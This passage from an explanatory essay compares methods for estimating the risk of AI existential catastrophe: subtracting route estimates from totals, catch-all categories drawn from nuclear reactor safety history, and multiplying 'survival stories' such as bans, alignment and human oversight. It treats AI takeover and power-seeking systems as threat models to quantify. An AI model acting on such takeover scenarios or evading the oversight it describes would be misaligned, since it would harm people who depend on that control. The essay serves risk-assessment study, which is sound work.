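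Dividing 5% by 88% to get a reassuring total of 5.7% doesn't work, because the 88% is how often models named rogue AI as the most likely cause, not rogue AI's share of the risk. If every model gave rogue AI a 40% chance and the other three causes 20% each, all of them would name rogue AI, although its share would be only 40%. The list also had no "other" option. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys, rather than independent judgements.

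### Subtraction

A simpler method is to ask one person for both the probability of the route and the total probability, for the same event, date and conditions. The difference between them covers the remaining routes, as with Lifland's 30% and 35–40%. This removes the main weakness of scaling, the need to assume that one person's share fits another person's estimate.

But the difference between two rough numbers can be very rough. If a person estimates the total at 37.5% and the route at 30%, and each estimate could be 3 points too high or too low, the remainder could be anything from 1.5 to 13.5 points. Rounding can also erase the remainder. Someone who thinks the route is 9% likely and the total is 12% might answer "about 10%" to both questions.

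The order of the questions may also matter. Someone who has just worked through six premises about power-seeking has one detailed story in mind, and might reach a total by adding a little to it. The organiser could ask half the respondents for the total first, to see whether the remainders differ. The organiser could also ask for the remainder directly, with a question such as "How likely is it that AI causes an existential catastrophe without any AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes?" If the answer is 15% and subtraction gives 7%, at least one of the person's three numbers needs to change.

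When a group gives estimates, the organiser should do the arithmetic for each person before taking a median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it calculated AI's share of each respondent's total risk. If the organiser takes the medians first, the remainder can be negative, as with the AI Impacts medians.

People may also disagree about what belongs in the remainder. Some of the institute's forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the main dangers apart from AI were substantial by themselves. Two people who expected the same events could report different remainders unless the question specified what to include.

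Subtraction also misses any danger the person has never considered. Someone who hasn't thought about gradual disempowerment probably leaves it out of their estimate of the total risk as well as the single-route estimate.

### A category for everything else

In 1981 the engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published what became their field's standard definition of risk. They said a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The answer to the first question is a list of scenarios, and critics had objected that such a list can never be complete.

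Kaplan and Garrick suggested completing the list of scenarios with a catch-all category. The argument is then about how probable the catch-all is, which they thought analysts should settle from evidence, as they would for any other category. One piece of evidence is that no unlisted accident has happened so far.

That evidence is often weak. Suppose an engineer thinks unlisted reactor accidents happen either once in 1,000 reactor-years or once in 20,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) The chance of seeing no such accident in 400 reactor-years is 67% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to

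$$\frac{0.67}{0.67 + 0.98} = 0.41$$

After 4,000 reactor-years without an accident, it would be about 2%. For AI, the only years that count are those with systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. There have been very few, if any, so the lack of a catastrophe to date is weak evidence about the catch-all.

#### What nuclear engineers learned

The nuclear industry has tested its lists of scenarios against experience for half a century. The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and published by the American government in 1975, used fault trees and similar diagrams to estimate the risk from two nuclear plants. It estimated the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper limit of about 1 in 3,300.

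The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors, then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group endorsed the basic method, but it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low and thought that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also concluded that no such analysis can be mathematically complete, so analysts can only try to show that what they left out adds little to the risk. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

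Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

Rasmussen's team had considered this type of accident and stressed the danger of small leaks and human error. But analysts at the time mostly modelled operators who failed to take a necessary action, and gave much less attention to operators who misunderstood the situation and switched off working equipment. A list can therefore include the right type of accident but miss the most important way it could happen.

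The table compares the study's central estimate with what happened.

| Record | Reactor-years | Core-melt accidents expected at 1 in 20,000 | Core-melt accidents observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, up to Three Mile Island | About 400 | 0.02 | 1 |
| United States, up to 2026 | About 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| World, up to 2026 | About 20,000 | 1 | 3, involving five reactors |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. The worldwide rate is about 1 in 6,700 counting accidents, or 1 in 4,000 counting reactors. These rates are three to five times the central estimate but within the team's upper limit. Even if the central estimate were right for every reactor in the world, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents.

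The worldwide comparison is also somewhat unfair, because Chernobyl had a very different design from the two American plants in the study. Fukushima is more relevant because its reactors were similar to those at one of the two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The Fukushima reactors melted down after a tsunami flooded their backup power supplies. Rasmussen's team had judged that hazards from outside the plant added little to the risk.

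They also dismissed the risk from fires. But when the commission reassessed Peach Bottom in 1990, it estimated that fires contributed about four times as much to the risk of core damage as all the plant's internal failures. The biggest gaps were in categories the analysts had considered and dismissed too quickly. Most estimates of AI risk treat misuse and gradual disempowerment the same way.

The commission's later guidance, including a 1998 guide for decisions that use risk estimates and a 2009 report on uncertainty, separates three kinds of uncertainty. Analysts may have the wrong values for their inputs, they may have the wrong model, or they may have left something out. The last is called completeness uncertainty, and it covers two problems.

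The easier case is a risk that analysts know about but haven't modelled. The guidance lets them use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the risk is too small to affect the decision. If they can't show that, they need to model it properly. People estimating AI risk can do something similar. For example, gradual disempowerment by 2040 can't be more likely than AI replacing most human work by 2040. An estimator who gives that replacement a 10% chance can therefore cap the route at 10% without modelling anything else.

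Risks that nobody has thought of are a harder problem. For these, the commission requires safety margins and several independent layers of protection rather than relying on a probability. These measures are meant to give a plant a good chance of surviving a fault its designers never imagined. AI developers could likewise limit what any one system can do, whatever might make it dangerous.

#### How big should the catch-all be?

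The researchers who answered the 2020 survey gave "other scenarios" a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. If the five routes in the last section's example cover 75–80% of the risk, their 14.2% implies a total of 18–19%, with 4 or 5 percentage points coming from other scenarios. But this estimate also scales by share, so it has the same problems.

The 20% also includes scenarios that respondents already had in mind. Clarke and colleagues report that some respondents described their other scenarios in comments, and that most of these had no public write-up. Some respondents might have been thinking of something like gradual disempowerment, which is now a named route, so adding the full 20% to a modern list could count some dangers twice. When estimators move a route from the catch-all to the list, they should reduce the catch-all by whatever they had allowed for that route.

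On the other hand, people tend to make catch-alls too small. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" about 8%. Another group saw the tree with some branches removed. Their figure should have been about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it was only 14%.

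An estimator can also check how much probability an old list of scenarios would have missed. Clarke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that almost every scenario except superintelligence had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Their respondents gave superintelligence an average of 15–18%, so an earlier list containing only that scenario would have missed more than 80% of the probability. That figure overstates how much was newly discovered, because the influence-seeking scenario is partly a new version of the old worry about AI takeover. Even so, it gives good reason to doubt that a list from 2026 needs only a tiny catch-all.

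### Listing the ways to survive

The other methods start from ways that things could go wrong. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Lifland objected that this framing could make readers' estimates too low. He wrote that good players of strategy board games think about "win conditions", positions from which they would be confident of winning. He wanted forecasters to ask how likely humanity is to reach a lasting position in which nobody will deploy an AI system that takes over.

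His main reason was that many people and companies may eventually be able to build such systems. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to imagine a particular system or group of systems and ask whether it would succeed. But suppose that 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a takeover. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Someone picturing only one developer would think of a 5% risk, but if 20 developers each independently posed that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 64%. The true figure would be lower because the developers wouldn't be independent, since a fix that worked for one might work for all.

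Carlsmith replied that asking for a good outcome was too broad for his report, because he would also have had to consider misuse of aligned systems, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI. But anyone estimating the total risk of AI catastrophe has to consider misuse anyway, so some of that breadth helps them.

#### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne turn this idea into a calculation in *AI Survival Stories*. They list four ways for humanity to survive and ask how likely each is to work if the ones before it have failed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The table shows three of their imaginary forecasters.

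| Way of surviving | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity bans the research | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Probability that humanity is destroyed | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |

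For the alignment fan, for example, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The results vary widely. A strong optimist who gives each escape 90% gets 0.01%, while a hesitant pessimist who gives each one 5–25% gets 32–81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower end, but 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is 0.32.)

Cappelen and his co-authors argue that a low estimate of the risk requires a lot of confidence. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful, whether because of scientific barriers or a ban, must still be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would prevent catastrophe if it did, to keep the risk below 5%.

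#### Where the unlisted cases go

Carlsmith's chain lists the conditions for a disaster and counts every future that doesn't meet them as safe, so its estimate of the risk is too low if it leaves out a way for things to go wrong. An estimate based on a list of escapes is too high if the list leaves out a way to survive, because it counts every future without a listed escape as a disaster.

Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that they could add "other survival stories". If these had a 20% chance of coming true after the four listed stories had failed, the moderate optimist's risk estimate would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

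For the same event and horizon, the true total should therefore lie between the two kinds of estimate:

$$P(\text{a listed disaster}) \;\le\; P(\text{catastrophe}) \;\le\; 1 - P(\text{a listed escape})$$

Both limits need accurate inputs, and the upper one also needs escapes that prevent every kind of catastrophe. Alignment is the hardest case. Cappelen et al. define it by its result, that the goals of extremely powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity. But someone who gives alignment a 50% chance may be thinking only of systems that do what their operators want. Those systems could still help a dictator seize permanent power, or gradually replace people throughout the economy. If the estimate counts such futures as escapes, the upper limit could be too low.

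They also estimate a different event from Carlsmith's, over a longer period. They look ahead a few thousand years, so a ban has to last far beyond 2070. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but they don't count AI systems having political control if people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is therefore not an upper limit for Carlsmith's 5%, though the figures are close.

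#### The objection that escapes bias the answer upwards

Listing the ways we might escape disaster assumes that disaster happens unless something prevents it. *P(doom|AGI) is high*, a 2023 forum post, defends that assumption and puts the probability of doom if AGI is built at about 90%. It argues that nobody has solved the problems of specifying the right goals, making sure that systems learn them, preventing misuse, or coordinating the many groups that will have AI. Since failing at any one of these could be fatal, the post argues that Carlsmith was wrong to start by assuming we will be fine.

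A commenter replied that the post had assumed what it needed to prove. To show that any one of the four failures is enough for doom, the author would have to argue for each separately, supposing that the other three problems had been solved. Each argument would have several steps, all open to doubt.

The commenter is right that choosing a starting assumption isn't evidence for it. Someone using the same method to estimate the chance that washing machines will end civilisation might struggle to name what specifically prevents this, and might give each barrier they did think of only a modest chance of working. The method would then produce an alarmingly high probability, although nobody has a good reason to expect washing machines to be dangerous.

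The starting assumption of disaster is only as good as the specific reasons to worry about AI, such as the possibility that very capable systems will have goals that conflict with ours. Someone who finds those reasons weak should estimate how likely it is that humanity will need an escape at all, and multiply the estimate of disaster by that probability.

The result also depends on how many escapes the estimator thinks of. If each has a 20% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, listing four leaves a 41% chance of disaster, while listing ten leaves 11%. An estimator who is reluctant to give extreme probabilities, and so says 90% for an escape that is 99% certain to work, will overestimate the remaining risk tenfold.

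#### Using both lists

One person can make both lists and use each to check the other. Suppose the estimator with 14.2% for five listed routes by 2070 also considers how humanity might avoid all of them. They think there is a 35% chance that dangerously powerful AI won't exist by then. If it does, they give a 15% chance that governments will keep it locked away, then a 50% chance that both the systems and the people who control them will turn out to be safe, and finally a 30% chance that people will stop any disaster in time. The risk that remains is

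$$0.65 \times 0.85 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 = 0.193$$

or 19.3%. If these inputs and the 14.2% are about right, the total lies between roughly 14% and 19%, and the 5-point gap is the probability of futures that are on neither list. The estimator could try to describe a few of those futures and decide whether each would be a catastrophe. If the second calculation had come to 10% instead, the two lists would contradict each other, and the estimator would need to lower an estimate on the list of disasters or find a supposed escape that leaves one of the routes open.
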